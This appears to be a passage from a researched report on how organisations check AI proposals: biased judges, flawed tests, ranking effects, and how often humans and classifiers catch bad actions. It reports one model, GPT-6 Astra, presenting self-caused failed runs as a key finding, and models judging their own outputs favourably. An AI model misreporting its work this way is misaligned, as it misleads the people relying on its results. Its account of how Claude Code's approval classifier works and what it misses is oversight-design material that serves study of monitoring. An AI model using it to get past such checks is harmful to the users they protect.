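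If every score is equally reliable, the top applicant is still the best choice, but the manager should expect that applicant's ability to be lower than the score. If reliability varies, the highest score can be the wrong choice. Suppose applicant A scores 80 on a short application, where the model's errors have a standard deviation of 10, and applicant B scores 75 on a detailed one, where the standard deviation is 5. The best estimate of each applicant's ability lies between the score and the average of 50, and is closer to the average when the score is less reliable. The estimates are 65 for A and 70 for B. The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which makes this kind of adjustment.

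A simpler precaution is to rescore the winner with a check that was not used to choose it. In the example of three worthless options, an independent second estimate of the winner would average zero. Running the original check again helps only if its errors are random from one run to the next.

### Software tests as checks

Automated tests seem like a reliable way to accept code because they run the program instead of judging its appearance. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects, counts a model's code change as correct if it passes the tests for that problem. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release.

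OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details, so they rejected many correct solutions. In another 18.8 per cent, they tested for features that the problem description didn't mention. One test imported a function named "get_annotation", which wasn't in the description, so it rejected working solutions that lacked a function of that name.

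The auditors chose difficult problems, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But about 82 flawed problems is already 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500, well above the 5 to 10 per cent that the research group Epoch AI had estimated.

Retrying doesn't fix a test like this. Stroebl and colleagues treat wrongful refusals as a minor problem because the model can try again until a correct solution passes. They were unsure whether any check rejects every correct solution in practice. The "get_annotation" test comes close, because it rejects every correct solution that doesn't use the hidden name. It also favours a proposer that has seen the answer. On another problem with an undisclosed requirement, GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the missing detail and the software release that introduced it.

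OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of that benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, while others have tests so incomplete that partial fixes pass. Incomplete tests were the flaw human reviewers named most often for 9.4 per cent of all the tasks. The figure was 4.1 per cent in a review led by AI agents. False acceptances may be easier to overlook than wrongful refusals, since a passing result gives nobody a reason to investigate.

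Even sound tests cover only part of what an acceptor wants. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares test results with the decisions of four software maintainers from three projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), which are proposed code changes, without being told who or what had written them. Roughly half the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among the maintainers. Some had poor style or ignored the project's standards, while others didn't fix the problem or broke other code.

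METR measured that inconsistency by giving the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. Without this comparison, the AI-written changes would have looked even worse. A firm can do the same by mixing proposals it knows are good into an acceptor's queue.

In a small sample of failed changes, METR found that the tests had rejected a valid change on only 1 of 27 problems. That is much rarer than in OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI had picked problems that a strong model kept failing. METR's study used models from 2024 and 2025 and gave them only one attempt, with no feedback from the maintainers, so newer models, or the same models with a normal round of review, might do better. The study is still good evidence that passing tests and being acceptable to a maintainer are different standards.

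### Model judges

When nobody can write a test, organisations often use a model as the judge. Wang, He and colleagues (*Time to REFLECT*, 2026) examined how well 14 models judge research agents, which search for information and write reports with sources. They took records of agents' work and planted one error, such as a misread source or missing evidence, in a copy of each. Two human reviewers confirmed that the error appeared only in the altered copy. A judge succeeded if it gave the original a strictly higher score.

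The best judges scored the flawed version of the work lower than the unflawed version in 45.7 per cent of cases for errors in reasoning, 54.5 per cent for errors in using tools and 47.5 per cent for errors in the final report. Ties counted as failures, so these results aren't worse than guessing, but they show that judges often scored flawed work at least as high as the same work without the flaw. A single overall ranking of the judges would also mislead, because a judge's success can depend on the type of error. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 53 per cent of the tool errors but only 19 per cent of the reasoning errors.

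Judging one step or passage at a time raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 24 to 55 per cent on reasoning errors and from 33 to 57 per cent on errors in reports. Some errors, such as a report drifting off its topic, were easier to notice in the whole work, so a careful check would use both methods. Wang and colleagues also had judges pick the original from a group that included four to seven flawed versions, and every judge tested this way did worse. Each extra flawed version adds another chance for a mistaken score to be the highest, as the optimizer's curse predicts.

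A judge may also favour work that resembles its own. *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?*, a 2025 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, quotes an experiment in which models preferred résumés they had written to those written by people, even when the content was equally good. The bias ranged from 68 to 88 per cent across the major models. An applicant could therefore rise up the hiring manager's list by happening to use the same model as the firm. A model with this preference is also a poor choice for deciding between its own proposal and a colleague's.

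*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reviews evidence that models favour their own judgements, and those of models in the same family, even after accounting for quality. Researchers disagree about why. Models may recognise their own work, favour it because it is familiar, or have a style preference that affects both how they write and how they judge. If style is the cause, hiding the author's name won't help, but using a judge from another family might.

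Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves, so knowledge shared with the proposer is enough to produce a similar effect. In a comment on the forum post *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, a reader points out that two copies of a model will often give the same answer, so one will tend to approve the other's, right or wrong. A second copy of the proposer therefore adds almost nothing as a check.

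*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake that such a check might miss. In one of Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A judge that also considered the limit reasonable would have had no reason to object.

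### Combining weak verifiers

If no single judge is good enough, an organisation can combine several. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for this in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. Their system, Weaver, uses 33 verifiers, some of them language models acting as judges and others reward models, which are trained to score answers. A language model writes 100 answers to each question, and Weaver picks the one most likely to be correct given the verifiers' combined verdicts.

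Weaver gives more weight to more accurate verifiers. Suppose one check passes 90 per cent of good answers and 10 per cent of bad ones, and another passes 60 per cent of good answers and 40 per cent of bad ones. If the first refuses an answer and the second passes it, a simple vote is tied. But the first check's refusal divides the odds that the answer is good by 9, while the second's pass multiplies them by only 1.5. If 30 per cent of answers are good, this answer has a 7 per cent chance of being good.

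To set the weights, Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree, usually without knowing which answers are correct. If two verifiers make independent errors, their rate of agreement depends only on their accuracy and on the share of answers that are correct. Agreement rates for many pairs therefore provide enough equations to estimate each verifier's accuracy. Weaver needs correct labels for only about 1 per cent of the questions, which it uses to estimate the share of correct answers.

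The table below gives average results on four sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, with Llama 3.3 70B writing the answers.

| Method of choosing an answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Average the scores of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Take the most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| A perfect verifier | 91.9% |

A plain average of ten reward models was hardly better than taking the first answer, so most of the benefit came from choosing and weighting the verifiers well. Weaver's result is consistent with the ceiling Stroebl and colleagues found, because Weaver got much more out of repeated attempts by using a much better check. Running 33 verifiers on 100 answers takes a lot of compute, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the combined score, and it kept over 98 per cent of the accuracy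 with a tiny fraction of the compute.

Weaver's main weakness is its assumption that verifiers make independent errors. Verifiers that share a bias also agree often, so Weaver can rate them as accurate when they are making the same errors. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less, because the verifiers had similar biases on hard questions. Weaver also performed poorly on a set of competition problems for which very few of the 100 answers were correct, a situation similar to the example with only 5 good proposals in 100. An organisation would probably gain more from a few checks that work in different ways, such as a test, a database lookup and a judge from another model family, than from a larger number of similar judges.

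### Setting the threshold and handling uncertain cases

The right threshold depends on *C*, the loss from accepting a bad proposal, and *B*, the benefit lost by refusing a good one. Accepting is worthwhile when the chance that a proposal is good is higher than *C* / (*B* + *C*). If *C* is four times *B*, that chance must be above 80 per cent. A proposal that passes the single check in the first example has only a 79 per cent chance of being good, so the organisation would do better to refuse everything than to rely on that check. Passing two independent checks raises the chance to 97 per cent. That would also be enough for the computer changes in the earlier example, which require about 95 per cent because they earned £1,000 when sound and cost £20,000 when harmful.

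Many checks produce a score that isn't a probability. To convert it, an organisation can label a few hundred past proposals as good or bad, sort them into bands by score, and find the share of good ones in each band. It can then work down from the highest band to the first one that falls short of the required share, and set the pass mark at the bottom of the band above. If the system normally picks the highest of 20 scores, the labelled proposals should also be the highest scorers from groups of 20. Otherwise the pass mark will be too low, because these top scores are more inflated than ordinary ones.

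An average score can also hide a fatal flaw. In Epoch's October tests, the leading models met 65 per cent of the requirements for human staff, but Hong and colleagues note that the work on every task would have been sent back for revision or rejected. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in a later round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Each essential requirement should therefore be a separate condition for acceptance, so that good style can't make up for a wrong total.

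There is usually a third choice between accepting and refusing, which is to send the case to someone better placed to judge it. Suppose that accepting a correct refund draft is worth £10, accepting a wrong one loses £40, refusing is worth nothing, and having an employee review a draft costs £2. If the employee always judges correctly, the best rule is:

- refuse the draft if its chance of being correct is below 20 per cent;
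- send it to the employee if the chance is between 20 and 95 per cent;
- accept it automatically if the chance is above 95 per cent.

Employees who check drafts also make mistakes. If they pass 90 per cent of correct drafts and catch 80 per cent of wrong ones, the range worth sending them shrinks to between 59 and 91 per cent. The software would then refuse more of the doubtful drafts and accept more of the promising ones. An organisation that assumes its employees check perfectly will send them too many drafts.

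The same threshold sets the limit on retries. In the table of attempts, a proposal that passes on the third attempt has a 57 per cent chance of being good, and one that passes on the fourth has a 44 per cent chance. If the two errors are equally bad, the required chance is 50 per cent and the software should stop after three attempts. If a false acceptance is twice as bad as a wrongful refusal, it should stop after two. To find its own limit, an organisation has to record the attempt on which each proposal passed and label a sample of the proposals that passed on each attempt. The count should include attempts where a user rewords the request and resubmits it, because the check can make a mistake each time.

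Tasks that reach the limit are mostly hard, so whoever receives one should answer it before seeing any of the failed attempts, as with the hard refund cases.

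## Choosing between a single recommendation, a ranked list and an unranked set

Even a well-chosen threshold applies only to the proposals an acceptor looks at. A proposer can influence which proposals the acceptor looks at and how they judge them by leaving options out, ordering the rest, and attaching scores, labels or arguments.

### Leaving options out

When the hiring manager sees only the top ten of 200 applicants, the model alone has rejected the other 190. The loss to the firm depends on the model's accuracy and the length of the list. Suppose, as before, that ability and scoring errors both have a standard deviation of 10 points. If both follow a bell curve, the best of the 200 applicants makes the top ten only about 65 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, the manager can't hire that applicant, however carefully they read the list. With a list of 20, the best applicant is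 included about 80 per cent of the time.

A model that consistently underrates people who took time off to raise children can exclude the same people from every vacancy at every firm that uses it, whereas random errors would at least exclude different people each time.

Applicants seem to mind AI screening only slightly more than AI suggestions. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between hypothetical hiring processes. Compared with a process where AI decided alone, they were 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose one where a human decided after AI suggestions, and 25.7 points more likely if the human decided after AI screening. The difference is only three points, although screening lets a model reject people whom no human has considered. Firms are therefore unlikely to face much pressure from applicants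 to change how they screen.

A single recommendation leaves out 199 of the 200 applicants, and a manager who dislikes the one name can only ask for another or fall back on the reversion outcome. Kleinberg and Kleinberg's result that one proposal can be enough doesn't help much here, because it depends on setting suitable criteria beforehand, which is difficult in hiring.

### How order affects what people look at

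The order of a list can affect what people choose even when every option is included, because people often don't look at them all. A simple model with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a list has five equally good options, and people choose each one in proportion to how often it is viewed.

| Position | Chance that the reader looks at it | Chance that the reader chooses it |
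|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.9 | 37.5% |
| 2nd | 0.6 | 25.0% |
| 3rd | 0.4 | 16.7% |
| 4th | 0.3 | 12.5% |
| 5th | 0.2 | 8.3% |

The viewing chances add up to 2.4, so the reader chooses the top option 0.9 / 2.4 = 37.5 per cent of the time. The bottom option would have to be 4.5 times as appealing to the people who look at it to be chosen as often. An option the proposer left out has no chance of being viewed, so its quality makes no difference.

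This effect is hard to measure in ordinary records, because good options tend to be near the top. In *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2016) avoided this problem by using an experiment in which the travel site Expedia showed some customers hotels in random order. The data covered 166,036 searches, about a third of them with random listings. In the random listings, a hotel in the top five places was about six percentage points more likely to get a click than one below 20th place. But once people had clicked on a hotel, its position made no measurable difference to whether they booked it.

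Under Expedia's normal ranking, hotels near the top got more clicks and more bookings per click, because they tended to be better hotels. A firm that compares high-ranked and low-ranked options in its own records will therefore overestimate the effect of position.

Ursu's result is encouraging for acceptors because it suggests that people judge an option on its merits once they look at it. However, a hotel's page contains photographs and reviews that the list doesn't show, while a manager who opens an applicant's file and finds only the model's summary learns much less. The data also excluded searches without clicks, so the result may not hold for everyone.

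Experiments with search engines have produced mixed results on how much rank affects what people choose. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007), in *In Google we trust*, gave students search tasks with Google results in the normal order, with the top two swapped, or with all ten reversed. The students strongly favoured higher links even when those links were less relevant. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany in 2016. Position again had more influence than relevance on where students looked, but relevance now had more influence on what they clicked. Google's first result got about 80 per cent of the clicks when it was listed first and about half when it was listed last.

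Order still mattered in the repeat experiment. Nobody with the normal list clicked on Google's bottom five results, but each of those results got up to 10 per cent of the clicks when reversing the list moved them to the top. The groups were very small. Most of the students were studying library and information management or a related subject, so other people may follow the order more closely.

The tendency to pick the first option can disappear when a list is short enough to read in full. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that people answering multiple-choice questions with four options in random order picked the first option 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from an even split.

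A model acceptor can favour the first option even when it receives all of them. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), the model Qwen was asked to choose the best of four images. Researchers rotated the images so that each appeared once in every position, but Qwen chose the first image shown 52.5 per cent of the time and the last only 12.8 per cent. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* reports a positional bias in models that choose between two CVs.

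The order in which AI judges see candidates can change which one they rank first. *OSCAR* (2026) describes a method of correcting for this bias. On one benchmark where the candidates were AI models, the correction changed the top-ranked model from claude-v1 to GPT-4, which was also first in the human ranking.

### Ordering the evidence

A proposer can also influence a choice between just two options through the order in which it presents the evidence. For example, a model might give a manager 30 documents about two finalists and put the ones that favour one finalist at the top.

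*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) showed that biased search rankings can shift the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20 per cent or more. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) repeated one of that paper's experiments with the 2015 British election. Participants read short biographies of David Cameron and Ed Miliband, said whom they would vote for, and then had up to 15 minutes to use an imitation search engine. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages. For one group, the pages that most favoured Cameron came first. For another, those that most favoured Miliband came first, and a third group saw pages for each candidate in alternation.

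In the two groups with biased rankings, the number of people who supported the favoured candidate rose by 39.0 per cent. If 50 of every 100 people had supported that candidate before the search, about 70 would have afterwards.

Only 8.1 per cent of the participants showed that they had noticed the bias, and they shifted further than the others. A banner warning of the bias reduced the overall shift to 22.1 per cent, and labelling each result with the candidate it favoured reduced it to 13.8 per cent. Only alternating the results removed the effect completely. People still rely on the top results when the results alternate, but each side gets an equal share of them.

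About 86 per cent of the participants were from the United States, and on average participants knew little about Miliband, so British voters would probably have shifted less. But a manager often knows just as little about two applicants. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) found increases of 25.0, 30.9 and 17.8 per cent on three topics unrelated to elections, again among people without strong opinions.

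### Attaching labels

Labels can influence people's choices even when people can see every option. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for various jobs. Each task showed five male applicants. Two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to pick three people to interview, so anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant had to pick more from one racial group than the other. In most tasks, a label beside each résumé showed whether a simulated AI recommended that applicant.

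| AI recommendations for high-status jobs | Chance that most of the people picked were White |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One White and one non-White applicant | 49% |
| Biased towards White applicants | 75% |
| Only White applicants | 90% |
| Biased towards non-White applicants | 25% |
| Only non-White applicants | 9% |

Participants followed the labels closely in both directions. When the AI recommended only non-White applicants for these jobs, even people who called the recommendations poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White applicants.

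This is strong evidence that an acceptor can pass on a model's bias, but weaker evidence that people will accept bad proposals. The four qualified applicants were so similar that following the labels didn't lower the quality of the people picked, and the AI never recommended the unqualified one. Most participants also had little or no hiring experience. Wilson and colleagues tested only yes-or-no recommendations, so numerical scores could have a different effect.

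### Deference to position and deference to a machine

A person who picks the first name on a model's list may be deferring to its position, favouring it because it comes first, whoever put it there. Or they may be deferring to the machine, favouring the name because an automated system recommended it, as in automation bias. Shuffling the list helps with deference to position, while hiding the model's scores helps with deference to the machine.

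Participants in the experiments by Pan and colleagues and by Epstein and colleagues may have started at the top of the results out of habit or because they trusted the search engine. Either would produce the same clicks, so these experiments can't distinguish the two. Doing so requires an experiment that varies an option's position separately from the source of the recommendation.

Ursu's random listings have the same problem, because customers may have assumed that Expedia had put the best hotels first. But Ursu also studied position on its own. Expedia often places an advertisement for an unnamed hotel in fifth position, which pushes the fifth hotel on the list down to sixth. The same four hotels are still above it, so customers have no new reason to think it is worse, but it was about two percentage points less likely to be clicked. This suggests that people click less on lower hotels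 because reaching them takes more effort. The estimate is imprecise, though, and some customers may have clicked on the advertisement instead.

The multiple-choice questions and Qwen's image choices also isolate the effect of position, because nobody had presented the order as a recommendation. The people showed no preference for the first option, but Qwen showed a strong one.

Wilson and colleagues studied unranked recommendations, but all their labels came from an AI, so the experiment can't show whether the same labels from a colleague would have had as much influence. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) cites an earlier study that compared the two sources and found that recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI. People may therefore follow a model's labels because they follow advice in general, not because they especially trust machines.

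### What the alternatives cost when the ranking is good

A ranking can bias a decision and still contain useful information, which is lost if the ranking is removed. The table below continues the example of the 200 applicants, assuming that the manager correctly judges everyone whose application they read and hires the best of them.

| What the manager does | Average ability of the person hired |
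|---|---|
| Reads ten applications picked at random from the 200 | 65 |
| Accepts the model's single recommendation | 69 |
| Reads three at random from the model's top ten | 71 |
| Reads the model's top three | 74 |
| Reads all of the model's top ten | 76 |
| Reads all 200 | 77 |

If the manager judges perfectly, reading the ten shortlisted applications works nearly as well as reading all 200. If the manager's errors are as large as the model's, reading all ten and relying only on their own judgement gives an average of about 71, two points better than accepting the single recommendation. A list is therefore most useful to an acceptor who judges well.

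Random order gives everyone on the list the same chance of attention, but it doesn't make the manager read more. If the manager reads only three of the ten applications, shuffling them lowers the average from 74 to 71. Random order can also take the manager more time. In the experiment by Schultheiß and colleagues, the students spent 37.6 seconds looking at reversed results, compared with 16.5 seconds for the normal order. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, found that people searched for longer and were less likely to find the right result when it was low on the page.

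When the acceptor is a model, the software can show it the same options in several orders and accept its choice only if it is always the same. This takes only some extra computing. In one version of the Qwen experiment, the model made the same choice in every order on 46 per cent of the tasks. Its advantage over picking at random was about two and a half times as large on those tasks as on all the tasks together. A person could decide the tasks on which the model's choice changes with the order.

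An unranked set works well if the acceptor reads all of it. The average is then 76 in any order, so the main drawback of removing the ranking is that the manager can't safely stop early. Hiding the scores as well lowers the average by less than one point, even for a manager whose own errors are as large as the model's, because everyone on the shortlist already has a high score. Someone still has to appear first on the screen, and a new random order for each vacancy avoids giving the same surnames that advantage every time, as alphabetical order would.

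The firm could also group applicants whose scores are too close to distinguish. In the example, when two applicants' scores differ by two points, the one with the higher score is really better only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent when they differ by 20 points. The firm could put everyone within five points of each other in one group and shuffle the names inside it. This keeps most of the useful information, since the expected difference in ability between the top and bottom of a group is at most 2.5 points. However, a tiny difference in score can still put two people in different groups.

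None of these changes helps the applicants whom the model left out. To check whether any of them belonged on the shortlist, the firm could add two randomly chosen applications from the other 190 to the ten already there, without marking which are which. If the ranking is good, the manager will spend a sixth of their reading time on people who rarely get the job. The check also takes many vacancies to become informative. After 20 vacancies, the manager will have read 40 of these extra applications. If none of them deserved a place on the shortlist, the firm can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 7 per cent of the excluded applicants did. But 7 per cent of 190 is 13 people per vacancy. To lower that limit to two people, the manager would have to read about 300 extra applications and again find none that deserved a place.

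A more thorough approach is to let the acceptor search all the options. Kaya and Bogers studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters can view or skip a list of AI recommendations before they search a database of over 180,000 CVs. Across 58,765 jobs, recruiters who skipped the list chose candidates more fairly by gender than the AI did. The fairest results came from recruiters who looked at the list first and then searched for themselves.

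This evidence is useful because it comes from real recruitment, but the recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the difficulty of the job. Differences between the jobs may therefore explain part of the result. The study measured fairness, not how well anyone did in the job. Searching also takes a lot of work, as the recruiters looked at 106 CVs per job on average.

Using several proposers can also add people whom one model missed. The manager could receive a combined list that alternates between two models' choices, so that neither model's choices fill all the top places. But if the two lists of ten share eight names, the manager has 12 applications to read, and only two are from people who weren't on the first model's list. When the first model's ranking is good and the second's is worse, those two will usually be weaker than the first model's ten. An experienced colleague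 who nominates two people from the full pool may add more variety than a second model, but has to spend time reading applications.

The choice of display therefore depends mostly on how much the acceptor will read. A single recommendation suits an acceptor who can test the proposal against criteria set beforehand and has a good fallback. A ranked list suits an acceptor who will stop partway through, as long as the firm has checked that its order is better than chance. If a hiring manager has time for 12 applications, the firm should show the model's top ten and two from below the cut, in random order and without scores. If the manager has time for only three, shuffling the list would do more harm than good.

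## Measuring how often human approvers stop a bad proposal

An acceptor can read every option and still approve a bad one. Researchers can count how often this happens when a proposal has a right answer, as when a command either will or won't delete a customer database. In studies of software testers, doctors, data annotators, army cadets and others, the share of bad proposals that people stopped ranged from about 5 per cent to over 80 per cent.

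### Approval rates and catch rates

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding tool approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Anthropic thinks this suggests that many people are clicking without reading, but 97 per cent would also be the correct approval rate if 97 per cent of the proposed actions were sound.

The approval rate doesn't show whether people refused the right proposals, as with the two hiring managers who each approved 90 of 100 recommendations. But it does limit how high the catch rate can be. If 100 of every 1,000 commands were dangerous, a user who refused only 30 of the 1,000 could have stopped at most 30 per cent of the dangerous ones. Finding the actual catch rate requires knowing which proposals were bad, so researchers plant bad proposals or use cases whose answers they already know.

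### Permission requests in Claude Code

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests turned off.

In August 2026 Anthropic made a classifier, a model that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block, the default acceptor for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version, which works in four steps:

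1. The software allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. It also allows edits inside the project, which the user can review later.
2. A fast filter examines most other actions and answers only "block" or "allow". Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter flags an action, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning about it in writing. It looks for actions that are destructive, hard to reverse or aimed outside the user's own systems.
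4. If the model still blocks the action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages Claude has read, so Claude can't talk it into approving something. When Anthropic tried including this material, the classifier got worse at stopping actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

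In a test, the earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 such actions, most of which employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. It blocked only 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

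To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of them.

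| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped only from 937 to 943, because they stopped just 6 of the 116 that the classifier allowed. A tester's approval was also weak evidence that a command was safe. The testers approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands, so even if they approved every safe one, their approval multiplied the odds that a command was safe by only 1.16. Approval by a classifier that allows nearly all safe commands and 11 per cent of dangerous ones multiplies those odds by about 9.

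The testers also did worse later in a session. They stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early on, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The classifier's catch rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Unless the vendor chose at random when the command appeared, some of the fall may be due to people who click quickly, because they reach their fiftieth request sooner. Fatigue or habit is still the most likely explanation.

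The artificial task could have skewed the results in either direction. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than an engineer working on a live system, but they knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were obvious. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if customers let it run longer without interruption. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how many safe ones each side would have refused. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent, although this one appears to be far from that, judging by the 0.4 per cent in the earlier test.

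The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a permission request doesn't by itself make people check what they're approving, but weaker evidence about attentive engineers who know the system. Anthropic concedes that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

### Plans and harm in real use

Claude Code's users refuse 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of single actions. Plans arrive less often and describe the work in terms of what the user wants, so people may read them more closely. But users may also refuse a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, and nobody has counted how many of the refused plans were bad. The figures suggest that people pay attention to plans, but don't measure how often they catch bad ones.

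Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Harm of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier.

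This evidence comes from real work, but it has other weaknesses. Users chose which mode to work in, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest projects. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they would also differ if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode. A model graded the harm and may have made mistakes. The result is consistent with the planted-command study, but it can't establish on its own that the classifier prevents harm.

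### Doctors and a failing AI

Doctors have more expertise and more at stake than paid testers, but they can also miss a system's errors. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants, physicians and final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. More than a third were students. Participants learned that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in earlier tests, but during the experiment its recommendations were right 90 per cent of the time for the first ten sounds, then 60, 50 and finally 0 per cent.

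The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so they caught 58 per cent of the wrong recommendations, and guessing would have caught 50. In that block the recordings didn't even match the graphs shown with them. Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned on their own that the system had become less reliable. When Schlicker and colleagues asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

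Half the physicians classified each sound before seeing the AI's recommendation. Their unaided accuracy didn't fall significantly, so tiredness or harder recordings can't easily explain the decline. From the second block onwards, the physicians' final answers were less accurate than these unaided answers. Schlicker and colleagues found that the physicians' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. They tentatively suggest that the reported 96 per cent accuracy led the physicians to doubt themselves rather than the system.

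*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. One kind of DNA test requires at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so an estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold.

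Across 560 AI-aided estimates, the experts crossed the decision threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and turned a right answer into a wrong one in 38. The AI still reduced the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. An AI can therefore improve people's estimates overall and still cause new mistakes where a small difference decides the outcome.

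The 38 cases are 7 per cent of the 560 estimates, but this isn't the rate at which the experts accepted wrong advice, because the AI was right in many of the 560. Some of the 38 changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI, since people's estimates vary from one session to the next and no group repeated the task without help. A ten-second time limit didn't make these reversals more common, but it increased their average error from 19 to 28 percentage points.

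The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions had a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the system look credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones.

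### Errors that are easy or hard to see

The type of error can matter as much as who is checking. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them so they could control the errors.

| Error in the figure | Share caught |
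|---|---|
| A mistyped or invented number | 82% |
| A number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A number that broke the definitions | 31% |

People caught most errors they could find by comparing two numbers but missed most of those that required applying a rule, even though the definitions were at the bottom of every screen. A firm that tests its acceptors only on typing errors would get a misleadingly high catch rate.

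These participants caught obvious errors far more often than Anthropic's testers did, and one likely reason is that checking was their whole job. The testers were busy with a coding task that the permission requests interrupted. Parasuraman and Manzey link complacency to this situation.

People who were more favourable towards AI overlooked more errors. Sceptics rejected more correct figures but were still more accurate overall. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, either because it was too small or because people were already doing their best on a task they found hard.

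### When people resist wrong advice

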